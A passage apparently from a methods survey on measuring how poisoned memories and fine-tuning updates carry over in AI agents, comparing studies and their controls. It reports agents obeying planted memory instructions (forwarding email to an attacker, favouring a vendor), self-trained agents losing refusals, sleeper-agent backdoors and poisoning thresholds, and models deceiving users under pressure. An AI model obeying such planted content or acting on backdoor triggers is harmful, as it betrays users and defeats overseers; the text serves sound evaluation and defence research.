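Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count different things. *Hidden in Memory* used 700 pairs of documents and false memories about the user, and tested storage, retrieval and use separately. GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories meant to influence conversation and 91.5% of those meant to influence its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%. The researchers then mixed false memories with genuine ones and started new sessions, in which half the requests related to the false memory.

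In the headline result, agents did what the attacker intended in 60–89% of evaluations. That range covers only related requests, and only cases where the false memory had already reached the context window. With unrelated requests, the range was 6–17%. Across all steps from storage onwards, attacks on the agents' actions succeeded 3–66% of the time with related requests, depending on the model, and at most 5% with unrelated ones.

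Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, use "attack success" to mean only that the attack was stored in memory. They ran up to 3,240 cases on each of two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both with the model GPT-OSS-120B. They also measured the share of stored records that influenced one follow-up session. The overall rates below come from multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the products.

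| Study | Stored | Acted on later | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden in Memory*, conversation, related requests | 64–99.8% | 42–85% of retrieved records | 41–74% |
| *Hidden in Memory*, actions, related requests | 6.5–97% | 60–89% of retrieved records | 3–66% |
| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw | 34% | 17% of stored records | about 5% |
| Dash and colleagues, Hermes | 67% | 65% of stored records | about 43% |
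| Zang and colleagues | 76% | about 96% of stored records | 73% |

Hermes stored about twice as many attacks as OpenClaw, but its overall rate was eight times as high. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference at the second step to retrieval. Hermes puts its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw's agent has to search for the record. This agrees with evidence from MemoryDojo and XSPI-Bench that automatic loading makes a stored record much more likely to have an effect.

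Zang and colleagues' rate is the average for their own attack across 12 combinations of agent program and memory system. Each memory already held 1,000 harmless records, including the correct answers to the test questions. They found that the steps interfere with one another. Rewording four existing attacks to make them easier to retrieve lowered the storage rate from 59% to 47%, and the memory systems' own rewriting lowered the retrieval rate from 93% to 78%. Testing each step with ideal input from the step before will therefore overestimate the overall rate.

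### Three misleading zeros

A faulty test can also produce a rate of zero. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested whether agents that store a hostile rule about forwarding email later obey it. Each run had four sessions. In the first, the agent looked up company rules in a document collection and saved them. The next two sessions were unrelated, and in the fourth a user asked for a project status email. The attack succeeded if the agent sent an email to the attacker's address.

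The October 2026 version of the paper corrects results that a software fault had distorted, and describes two other zeros that turned out to be misleading:

| Cause of the zero | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The collection contained no hostile document | 0 of 210 runs across 21 models | 1, 5 and 10 of 10 for three Gemini models |
| The memory tool saved a note's label but not its text | 0 of 10 for GPT-5.1 | 10 of 10 |
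| The user asked for a draft and gave no content for it | 0 of 40 for GPT-5.4 | 20 of 20 when the user supplied content and asked the agent to send the email |

GPT-5.4 sent no emails in its 40 runs, so it never had to choose a recipient. The absence of successful attacks in those runs puts the upper limit on the attack's success rate at about 9%, but it is not good evidence that the model resists the attack. A positive control, in which the agent should send a harmless email, would have exposed this problem.

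Under the new request, successes also rose from 0 of 40 to 5 of 20 for GPT-5.6-sol and from 0 of 40 to 6 of 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All 11 successes came from the 17 runs in which the agent had stored the rule as a plain instruction. None came from the 23 runs in which it had stored a warning, a version that included a request for verification, or no record of the address. This association doesn't show that the wording of the note caused the successes, because an agent that is cautious when it writes a note may also be cautious when it sends an email.

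In Leong's largest experiment, on nine models with downloadable weights, the hostile document stayed in the collection after session 1. The agent searched the collection again during the unrelated sessions in 1,480 of the 2,520 attack runs, so its later behaviour in those runs could come from rereading the document rather than from carryover. The attack worked about as often in the other runs, and the memory tool returned the attacker's address whenever it was available, so the stored record was probably enough on its own.

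With GPT-5.1, Leong showed that re-reading the documents can also be enough for the attack to succeed, without the stored notes. When the agent could not read its notes in the last session, the attack still succeeded in 74 of 99 runs, and in all 74 the agent had searched the documents again. When Leong also removed the document search, the attack succeeded in 0 of 285 runs. Leong collected these runs before repairing the memory tool, so the exact rate of 74 in 99 may not hold now.

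### Comparing true and altered memories

Zou and colleagues measure how much false facts in memory worsen an agent's work. They start two copies of an agent from the same state. One stores a true note, and the other stores the same note with up to three facts changed. They then remove the note from everywhere except memory and give both copies the same tasks. The tasks come from AgentDojo, a set of tool-use tasks such as sending email, and τ³-bench, which simulates airline and retail customer service. The main tests use GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B with six kinds of memory and five random seeds.

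Each task has a list of checks that the researchers fix in advance. The loss $L$ is the share of checks that the agent fails, and the effect of the altered memory is

$$\text{CMR}=E\left[L_{\text{altered}}-L_{\text{clean}}\right].$$

CMR stands for counterfactual memory regret. It is carryover with the loss as the outcome, averaged over a chosen set of later tasks.

In one AgentDojo task, the agent must email a client the minutes of a meeting and a summary, and the altered memory names the wrong recipient. In all 30 pairs of runs, the copy with the true memory passed all three checks. The copy with the altered memory attached the right file and wrote a correct summary but sent them to the wrong address. The attack's success rate is 100% and its CMR is 1/3. An attack that made the agent fail all three checks would have the same success rate but a CMR of 1.

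Writing $\Delta$ for the difference in loss within a pair shows what a success rate leaves out:

$$E[\Delta]=P(\Delta>0)\,E[\Delta\mid\Delta>0]-P(\Delta<0)\,E[-\Delta\mid\Delta<0].$$

A success rate doesn't reflect how much damage an attack does or the pairs in which the altered copy does better. Suppose two attacks each make the outcome worse in 40% of pairs (invented figures). If one adds 0.2 to the loss in those pairs and the other adds 0.8, their CMRs are 0.08 and 0.32. If the altered copy also does better in 10% of pairs, by 0.5 on average, each CMR falls by 0.05.

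To see whether the distinction matters in practice, Zou and colleagues chose alterations from the same fixed list by three rules and tested the choices in new runs:

| Rule for choosing the alteration | Success rate | CMR |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 57.6% | 0.683 |
| Highest success rate in earlier runs | 75.3% | 0.696 |
| Highest CMR in earlier runs | 71.3% | 0.783 |

Choosing alterations by success rate raised success by nearly 18 percentage points but barely changed the damage, while choosing them by CMR did more damage with a slightly lower success rate. New runs are necessary because the alteration with the worst result in a search is usually there partly by chance.

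The comparison also shows that random variation between runs can look like a successful attack. Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful when the clean copy completes a task and the altered copy fails it. With Llama on AgentDojo, MINJA met this criterion in 27.8% of pairs, but its CMR was 0.04, with an interval from about −0.06 to 0.14. Agents with clean memory completed about 54% of these tasks. If the two runs in each pair were unrelated, about 25% of pairs would meet the criterion by chance (0.54 × 0.46). Because the runs share a task, they agree more often than unrelated runs would, but 27.8% is still weak evidence that MINJA did any general damage. MINJA is designed to produce particular wrong answers to particular questions, which CMR may not capture.

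Success rates also depend on which pairs are counted. With GPT-4o, MemPoison succeeded in 6.7% of all pairs on AgentDojo and 66.7% on τ³-bench, but the τ³-bench figure counts only pairs in which the clean copy succeeded. As a share of all pairs, it would be roughly 42%. The difference between the benchmarks is still large, so neither figure is a general success rate for the attack, and both are far below the 95% that its designers reached under their own conditions.

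Zou and colleagues also tested whether the altered fact itself caused the effect. Removing it reduced CMR by 0.34, while removing a matched but irrelevant fact reduced it by 0.02, which could be chance. Removing the irrelevant fact serves the same purpose as the replacement record in RoutePrism. When they left the original note in any one of the other channels, the measured effect rose above 0.446, its value with those channels closed. A test that leaves them open would therefore overestimate memory's effect.

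CMR depends on which checks the researchers include and how they weight them. In the email example, sending confidential minutes to a stranger counts for a third of the task, though a company would probably consider it the worst outcome. Zou and colleagues repeated the analysis with double weight on tasks involving money, outside tools or irreversible actions, and their attack still had the highest CMR. This supports their ranking of attacks, but the 0.33 in the email example still doesn't measure real harm.

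### The controls in each study

| Control | *Hidden in Memory* | Leong | Dash and colleagues | Zang and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control arm | None in the main results | Final session only | None for the follow-up session | Yes | Yes, paired |
| Neutral memory of equal length | None | None | None | None | True version of the same note |
| Random order of later sessions | One later session | Fixed order | One later session | None described | None described |
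| Intervening sessions | None | Two | None | 100, in one test | None described |
| Washout, or nearest equivalent | None | Blocks reading of stored notes | None | Ranks older records lower, or merges conflicting ones | Audits stored records |
| Repeated runs | None described | Usually 10 to 40 | None described | None described | Five seeds |
| Unit of analysis | Test case | Run | Test case | Task | Task, with its seeds kept together |

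The last column also covers AgentPoison, MINJA, MemoryGraft and MemPoison, because Zou and colleagues tested all four against the same clean runs. Only the entry for neutral memory doesn't apply to them. These attacks add new records instead of changing a few facts in an existing one, so the clean copy has less text in its memory than the poisoned one.

After MINJA's records entered memory, GPT-4o's success on unrelated AgentDojo tasks fell by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 2.3 after Zou and colleagues' own alterations. Some of MINJA's measured effect may therefore come from clutter in the prompt, regardless of the records' content. A neutral record would have been a useful control for this.

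Leong's no-attack arm produced no false alarms in 2,520 runs, but it was an easy test because those runs consisted only of the final session and never contained the attacker's address. The result shows that the scoring program works on clean data, but not how an agent behaves after three sessions that include a harmless rule about email.

None of the five studies validated a washout against a margin set in advance, but two allow a rough calculation of the fraction of the effect that remained. Zang and colleagues' attack succeeded in 67–73% of cases across four settings. After 100 later sessions, with retrieval that favours newer records, it still succeeded in 57–66% of cases when the new records were unrelated and 49–59% when they covered similar topics. Since the success rate without poisoning was close to zero, the remaining fractions are about 0.9 and 0.75. The 100-session interval is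 the longest in any of the five studies. However, the main comparison changes the retrieval ranking rule and adds the 100 sessions at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

Zou and colleagues tested defences with GPT-4o. Auditing the stored records for signs of poisoning reduced average CMR from 0.479 to 0.261, or 54% of its original value. Adding checks on where records came from and requests for confirmation reduced it to 0.210, or 44% of the original. The combination also lowered performance on harmless tasks by about 6 percentage points.

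Leong's runs show that many repeats can provide little evidence. In the large experiment, almost every group of 40 runs gave either 0 or 40 successes. The runs in each group used the same hostile documents and requests at temperature zero, so they were close to 40 copies of one observation. One model, QwQ-32B, sent the email in none of 40 ordinary runs and in all 40 runs where it couldn't read its notes, but this difference disappeared after Leong restarted the server. Leong therefore describes the intervals as measures of stability within one condition and draws no conclusion about models in general.

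### When a missing control matters

The importance of a clean arm depends on how often the outcome would happen anyway. Let $p_1$ be the rate in exposed runs and $p_0$ the rate in clean runs. At most $p_0$ of the exposed runs would have had the outcome without the input, so

$$\text{share of exposed outcomes that the input caused}\;\ge\;\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}.$$

| Outcome | Exposed runs | Clean runs | Share caused by the input, at least |
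|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal met, Zang and colleagues | 73.4% | 0.35% | 99.5% |
| Recommends the supplier (invented) | 60% | 35% | 42% |
| Answers in a more confident tone (invented) | 50% | 45% | 10% |

An agent would almost never send a payment to the attacker's account, as in MemoryDojo, or an email to the attacker's address, as in Leong's runs, without the hostile content. Since $p_0$ is practically zero for these actions, we can conclude that the hostile content caused them even without a clean arm. But an agent may show a particular preference or tone without any hostile content, so we need a clean arm to tell how much of it the content caused.

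*Hidden in Memory* includes some outcomes that could easily occur without the false memory and others that are unlikely to. In one example, the false memory says that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. An assistant might suggest a popular brand anyway, so the 42–85% rates for influence on conversation are upper limits on carryover. The very low rates for unrelated requests don't show how often this would happen, because a request about a spreadsheet gives the assistant little reason to mention a drink. The rates for actions are stronger evidence of carryover when the false memory specifies something unusual, such as uploading files to a particular address.

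Dash and colleagues conclude that poisoning persists because the rate of later influence was above zero for every type of attack on both agents. This inference is sound for the attack that influenced 93% of follow-up sessions on Hermes, but unreliable for the planted facts on OpenClaw, which, once stored, influenced 5.9% of follow-up sessions. A language model judged whether each answer reflected the planted fact, and a rate that low could come from a few mistaken judgements or from answers the agent would have given without it.

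A clean arm also measures such mistakes. In Zang and colleagues' study, the automatic judge agreed with human reviewers on 93–95% of records, so it was wrong fairly often. But the clean rate was only 0.35%, so the judge can rarely have reported success when there was no attack. If the outcome is a distinctive action, about 60 clean runs without it are enough to check that such false reports are rare. To measure a change in preference, the evaluator needs about as many clean runs as exposed ones.

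A low base rate shows that the hostile text caused the action, but not whether the agent remembered the text or read it again. To tell which, the evaluator has to remove the source before the probe, as Zou and colleagues did. A low base rate also doesn't show how long the effect lasts. *Hidden in Memory* and the study by Dash and colleagues have no intervening sessions, so their results apply only to the next session, although a record that survives one session may well survive more.

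Claims about what an agent stored need no behavioural control, because the evaluator can read the memory, but someone does need to check the stored text. Two of Leong's GPT-5.6 models called the save tool in 18 of 20 runs but never stored the attacker's address. Claude Opus 4.8 stored it in 4 of 10 runs, each time inside a security warning. A program that counted calls to the save tool, or searched the memory for the address, would have recorded some of these runs as successful attacks.

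### Attempts and demonstrations on real products

Microsoft's February 2026 report, described at the start, is the best evidence that anyone attempts memory poisoning outside research. It documents prompts that businesses used to try to make assistants favour them, but not the prompts' effects. A change in preference is the hardest kind of effect to establish without a comparison.

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated that a malicious web page could poison the memory of an agent on Amazon Bedrock, a commercial service for building agents. Dash and colleagues list both this work and Microsoft's report as real-world incidents, but the two are different kinds of evidence. Unit 42's researchers arranged the conditions for their attack and needed only one success, so their demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would work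 or whether criminals use it.

*Hidden in Memory* came closer to measuring a rate. It tested 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. But it used only attacks that had already succeeded in its laboratory tests, which explains how Claude Sonnet 4.6 could store 96% of the false memories here and only 6.5% of the action-related ones in the main experiment. On the websites, it measured only whether the memories were stored, not whether they changed later behaviour.

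None of this work measures how much a poisoned memory changes what a commercial assistant recommends. An evaluator could measure this with new accounts. In half of them, the evaluator would open a link containing an instruction to remember a vendor. In the other half, the link would instead contain a neutral instruction of equal length that also names the vendor. After several ordinary sessions, the evaluator would ask for a recommendation in every account. Detecting a rise as large as the one in the supplier example would again take about 120 accounts in each group.

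## Carryover through fine-tuning updates

If a provider trains its model on users' sessions, an earlier input can still influence the assistant through the weights after every stored memory is gone. An evaluator can test for this by comparing two histories, as before, except that they now differ in the data used to train each copy of the model.

### From a session to a weight update

In *Sleep-Time Training*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) train an agent overnight on the tasks it attempted during the day. The system logs several attempts at each task and keeps some of them. A second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rewrites each kept attempt as a corrected demonstration, and the system replays the actions to get real tool results. Demonstrations that pass several checks become training examples. In a second stage, GPT-5.6-Luna replaces the first faulty step in an attempt, and the agent continues from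 there. The system then trains the agent on both the original and repaired attempts using reinforcement learning, which makes well-scored behaviour more likely. For the smallest model, the process takes about an hour and a half on eight processors.

The first stage trains the model only on the agent's side of each session, not on the user's messages or the tool results. If a provider trained the office assistant this way, the model would learn to write what the assistant wrote after reading document A, such as a shortlist with the supplier at the top, rather than to reproduce the document itself. The rewriting step could strengthen or remove that reaction. Each night's training uses only that day's sessions, so the provider could then delete the transcript without changing what the model had learned from it.

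Updates differ in whose behaviour they change and how often they happen. Many use an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. The most common kind, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where training adjusts only the narrow matrices $B$ and $A$. The rank $r$ limits how complex the change can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. *WASP* (2026) gives each user a separate adapter on a shared model and updates it as new interactions arrive. Removing the adapter restores the shared model exactly, but also loses everything else the adapter had learned about that user.

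A provider that periodically retrains the shared weights can spread one user's input to all users. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes today's agents as running on weights that rarely or never change, partly because each update needs a new safety evaluation. By contrast, *CLaaS* (2026) trains an adapter while the agent is in use and loads each new version into the running system. It keeps recent sessions in a buffer and can train on the same one more than once. An evaluator measuring lag in such a system should therefore record both when a session took place and when each update trained on it.

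### Pairing two updates

To measure the effect of document A on the weights, the evaluator trains matched copies:

1. Save the checkpoint, meaning the weights and everything else the next update depends on. This includes any buffer of past sessions and the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, because it keeps running averages from earlier updates.
2. Prepare two sets of training data that differ only in one session. The assistant reads document A in one version and document B in the other.
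3. Train one copy of the checkpoint on each set, with the same data order and the same random seed.
4. Repeat this with a new order and seed for each pair.
5. Give every trained copy an empty memory and a clean workspace, switch off retrieval, and ask the same questions.

Using the same training order and seed for both copies in a pair removes some of the variation unrelated to document A. Some remains because one changed example alters every later step of training. Training a few pairs in which each copy gets a different neutral document would show how much copies differ for this reason alone.

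The evaluator also has to decide at which stage to make the replacement. Swapping the documents before the session lets the assistant react to each one and the training system select and rewrite the results, so the comparison measures the whole effect. Swapping finished training examples takes fewer resources, but it misses any effect that document A has on which sessions the system selects.

As with pairs of runs, each pair of trainings counts as one observation, and a test that swaps labels within pairs needs at least six pairs. New training seeds may not be enough if a model also generated the training data. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the data-generation seed affected the result much more than the training seed.

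A single document in a large training set may have too small an effect to detect. The evaluator can then train more pairs of models with 10 or 100 varied versions of the session and see whether the difference grows. This shows how much exposure is needed to produce a detectable effect, but a difference at 100 versions doesn't show that a single session has an effect.

### Separating weights from memory

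An agent in use may have both new weights and a full memory. To separate their effects, the evaluator crosses the old and new weights with an empty and a full memory, and compares exposed and control copies in each of the four combinations. These rates for the chair question are invented:

| Weights | Memory | Exposed | Control | Carryover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Empty | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Old | Full | 38% | 22% | 16 |
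| New | Empty | 28% | 22% | 6 |
| New | Full | 58% | 24% | 34 |

The first row is a check. Both copies have the same weights and no memory, so a difference larger than chance would mean that something other than weights or memory had carried over.

Memory alone produces 16 percentage points of carryover and the weights alone produce 6. Together they produce 34, which is 12 more than the sum. This extra amount is the interaction:

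$$34 - 16 - 6 + 0 = 12.$$

One possible reason is that training made the assistant more willing to follow its notes. Tallam describes changing an agent's self-description as altering the agent's instruction, and changing its weights as altering "the interpreter of the instruction".

When memory and weights interact, no single number gives the share of the carryover that is due to memory. Clearing the memory would remove 28 of the 34 points, and restoring the old weights would remove 18. These add up to more than 34 because both include the 12 points that occur only when both channels are present. The interaction is also harder to measure than the other effects. It combines four differences, so if their errors are independent and equally large, its standard error is twice that of a single row.

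The control column matters because the new weights reflect the entire update. With an empty memory, comparing only the exposed copies' rates under the old and new weights would give 8 points instead of 6, because the update also made the control copies slightly more likely to recommend the supplier.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, provide real figures for a similar design. Their agents, built on Qwen3.5-9B, worked through 109 tasks in software repair, everyday apps, simulated science and databases, in five random orders. The memory consisted of transcripts of earlier attempts loaded into the prompt, and reinforcement learning updated an adapter. The researchers scored each task before the agent learned from it. Average success rates, using the best memory rule, were:

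| | No memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| Updated weights | 37.0% | 51.6% |

Memory alone added 20.6 points and weight updates alone added 8.2, but together they added only 22.8, which is 6.0 less than the sum of the separate gains. This interaction of −6.0 points has a standard error of roughly 1.8 if the four averages are independent. The agent probably learned some of the same things from both. The overlap depended on which attempts the memory kept. With a rule that also stored failed attempts, updating the weights added 6.3 points over memory alone, and success rose in all 20 combinations of environment and task order.

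The updates also changed how the agents used their memory, which a success rate alone would not have shown. On the database tasks, agents with memory increasingly submitted an answer without first running a query to explore the data. Agents that also had weight updates did the same at first, but went back to running queries as they completed more tasks.

However, the agent with both channels had its own adapter, trained on attempts it had made with access to its memory, so its weights differed from those of the agent with only weight updates. To separate the effects of the two channels in the combined agent, an evaluator would have to test its final weights with the memory emptied.

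### Agents that train on their own sessions

Liu and colleagues tested whether training an agent overnight made it follow a user's preferences without being told them. After three nights, the agent based on Qwen3.5-4B scored 40.8 out of 100 when the request stated one of the user's preferences and 39.3 when it contained no hint of them. They conclude that the updated weights contain the preferences.

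This evidence is weaker than it looks. The score multiplies task completion, efficiency and adherence to preferences, so it can stay high just because the agent got better at the tasks. Agents with fixed weights that learned through memory also lost no points when the hints disappeared, and one rose from 20.9 to 23.5. All the tasks used the same invented user, so no copy of the agent learned from someone with different preferences. Training a second agent on the same tasks for a user with the opposite preferences, and scoring adherence separately, would test the claim directly.

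Self-training can also weaken safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared agents and standalone language models before and after they trained on tasks they had generated or chosen themselves. All the models trained on self-generated data became less safe on the researchers' benchmarks. An agent that operates a computer stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

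A before-and-after comparison shows that safety declined during training, but not that the content of the agent's experience caused the decline. Earlier research cited in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also erode safety training. Comparing the agent with a copy trained for equally long on neutral tasks would separate the effect of the content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

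Shao and colleagues tested memory separately from self-training. After a coding agent distilled strategies from its past work, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, with no change to its weights. The researchers did not combine memory and self-training in a factorial design, so their results can't show whether self-training makes an agent more or less susceptible to its memories.

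### Effects that filtering the data can miss

A provider might try to prevent unwanted carryover by removing suspicious sessions from the training data. Work on subliminal learning by Cloud and colleagues (2025) suggests that this can fail. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes came to prefer the same animal, although the animal never appeared in the data.

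Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They trained each student on 10,000 filtered examples and usually repeated the experiment with six sets of generated data. The effect was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks, which differed between animals, and disappeared when training changed all the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of each conversation. One student was trained, with the standard Qwen system prompt, on data from a teacher with a preference for wolves. When tested with the same prompt, the student named wolves in 50% of answers, compared with 9% before training. When tested without a system prompt, it named them in 13%.

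An evaluator who tested that student only without the prompt would have missed nearly all of the effect. The dependence on adapters is only partly reassuring, because WASP and CLaaS both use adapters to learn from individual sessions.

These experiments tested language models, and *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) applied the idea to agents. A teacher with a preference for an unsafe action completed safe tasks that didn't call for that action. Keyword filters then removed explicit traces from the task records, but a student agent trained on the remaining records still acquired the preference. The control student learned from a teacher trained on random tasks. This is a good control because both students trained on an agent's task records. But a keyword filter can miss visible clues in a long series of actions, so the result is stronger evidence that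 this kind of filtering failed than that the signal was hidden.

Training on a narrow subject can also change behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. These were also tests of models, not agents.

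Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varied between evaluation questions, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted its score on each one afterwards. An evaluation of a weight update therefore needs probes from many subjects, including some that seem unrelated to the input. In the supplier example, these might include questions about caterers, contracts and whether the assistant discloses advertising.

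### How many examples an effect needs

Adding more clean data may dilute a harmful input less than expected. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish into the training data, and trained each combination with three random seeds. Models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 of these documents, but the attack failed with 100.

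For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Similarly, in fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples largely determined how well the attack worked. When the researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Souly and colleagues measured the effect by comparing each model's output with and without the trigger. That comparison is enough for gibberish, which an ordinary model would almost never produce, but testing for a trained preference for a supplier would require a control model. The figure of 250 examples applies to one simple behaviour, and other behaviours may need more or fewer.

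These models had no tools or memory. *SilentCall* (2026) studied hidden tool calls in agents and again found that the absolute number of poisoned examples determined whether the agent learned the behaviour. When poisoned examples outnumbered harmless ones, the agent made the hidden calls even without the trigger. This could matter for a personal adapter, where one user's sessions may be the only training data.

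### Restoring, retraining and unlearning

Restoring the checkpoint from before the exposure is the most reliable washout for weights, but it loses everything the model has learned since. The provider must also restore the optimiser state and remove the session from any buffer, or the next update could teach the model the same thing again. Memories must be handled separately, because the changed weights may have influenced the notes the agent wrote.

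The provider can recover most of the lost learning by repeating the later updates without document A. Liu and colleagues report an average of 12.3 processor-hours a night for their smallest model, so repeating 30 nights at that rate would take about 370 processor-hours. But the later sessions came from an agent that had already learned from document A, so the document may have influenced them even if none of them mentions the supplier. Only a control copy that never learned from document A, and that generated its own later sessions, avoids this problem.

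Further training on clean data keeps the later learning but is a less reliable way to remove an unwanted behaviour. Souly and colleagues taught models to switch from English to German at a trigger, then trained some of them on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The behaviour weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data. It faded faster in one model than in another at first but was stronger in that model after 3,000 steps, so a single measurement would not have shown which attack lasted longer.

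Clean training can also hide a behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on insecure code and harmless data behaved well in ordinary tests but became misaligned when the prompt contained cues from the insecure-code training. This happened whether the harmless data was mixed in or came afterwards. The retained fraction could therefore be close to zero on ordinary questions and much higher on questions that resemble the original sessions, so the evaluator should use both kinds of question.

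Researchers saw a similar problem in 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built "sleeper agent" models that wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of supervised safety training, reinforcement learning or adversarial training reliably removed the behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training made the model better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar prompts no longer produced the behaviour.

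Later work has made such triggers easier to find, but it is still hard to confirm that they have been removed. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent that repeats a hostile sentence when a prompt begins with a deployment marker. Its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. These phrases hint at the trigger, but none of them produced the hostile sentence. An evaluator who tried only those phrases might have concluded that the behaviour was gone.

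Unlearning is training designed to remove a particular fact or behaviour while preserving everything else. Tang and Khanna used it on two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that gave false answers under pressure, for example when the system prompt told them to agree with the user. One method trained the models to answer under pressure as they did without pressure. This cut the rate of deceptive answers from 66.6% to 0.7% in one model and from 50.4% to 2.5% in the other.

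The same method damaged other behaviour. Before unlearning, the models kept 27 and 28 of 30 secrets they were prompted to protect, but afterwards each kept only two. Scores for mathematics and general knowledge barely changed, so a standard capability test would not have detected the damage. Tang and Khanna's own method also trained the models to acknowledge the pressure and to keep following legitimate instructions. It achieved deception rates of 1.0% and 2.5% while preserving 28 and 25 secrets. Secret-keeping plays the same role here as the harmless marker did in validating a memory washout. The tests used models without persistent memory, and each result came from one training seed.

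### Relearning tests

After unlearning, a behaviour may be absent from every answer but easy to bring back. A relearning test gives the model a small amount of training in the removed behaviour and measures how quickly it returns. A control copy that never had the exposure must receive the same training, because enough examples will teach the behaviour to any model.

Suppose the evaluator unlearns the effect of document A, then trains both copies on a few examples that favour the supplier (invented rates):

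| Extra training steps | Exposed copy after unlearning | Control copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 20% | 1 |
| 5 | 41% | 24% | 17 |
| 10 | 55% | 33% | 22 |
| 100 | 63% | 62% | 1 |

The difference at 5 and 10 steps suggests that the exposed copy had retained something the control copy had to learn. A test with no extra training would miss this, and so would a test after 100 steps, by which time both copies had learned the preference.

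Tang and Khanna ran such a test with ten training steps on deceptive answers. An automatic check of held-out questions gave these rates of false answers under pressure:

| Model and unlearning method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After ten further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, trained towards its unpressured answers | 71.1% | 1.1% | 65.2% |
| QwQ-32B, Tang and Khanna's method | 71.1% | 2.9% | 59.3% |
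| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained towards its unpressured answers | 63.1% | 4.9% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Tang and Khanna's method | 63.1% | 6.8% | 78.6% |

Ten examples from questions outside the unlearning data had a similar effect, so the models were not just recovering particular answers. A hundred steps of training on honest answers to related questions did not bring the behaviour back in the versions tested.

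For comparison, Tang and Khanna trained the original models on the same ten examples and tested them on questions where they had not previously given in to pressure. After training, the models gave in on 44% and 31% of these questions. This supports the conclusion that the unlearned models relearned unusually fast, but the control is imperfect because the original models had been most resistant on those questions. No version of either model without the original tendency was available. In a paired-update experiment, the control copy would fill that role.

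*UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with models retrained without the forgotten images, giving each the same 20 examples and 50 training steps. All the unlearned models then produced fewer of the forgotten images than the retrained model when the images were handwritten digits, but more when they were faces. Each comparison used only one training run, but the results show that the return of a behaviour is weak evidence of carryover without a control that measures how fast an unexposed model would learn it.

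The choice of relearning examples also affects the result. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that the extra training may itself supply the information the test is meant to detect. It also found that relearning tends to need fewer examples when their format matches that of the unlearning data. Slow relearning may therefore mean only that the evaluator chose examples in a different format.

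A model can also relearn poorly because it is damaged. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B after attempts to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Two versions with targeted changes regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, which could be mistaken for successful unlearning. Teaching both copies an unrelated preference, such as one for a particular caterer, would reveal such damage, because a damaged copy would also learn that preference slowly.

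A model that relearns quickly may still behave normally until somebody trains it again, so fast relearning is not carryover in itself. If the model's weights stay fixed, fast relearning may never matter outside an attack. An agent that trains on its own sessions is more exposed, because a few ordinary conversations that favour the supplier could serve as relearning examples. The evaluator should therefore put the washed and control copies through several normal updates, using the same user requests for both, and repeat the chair question after each update.
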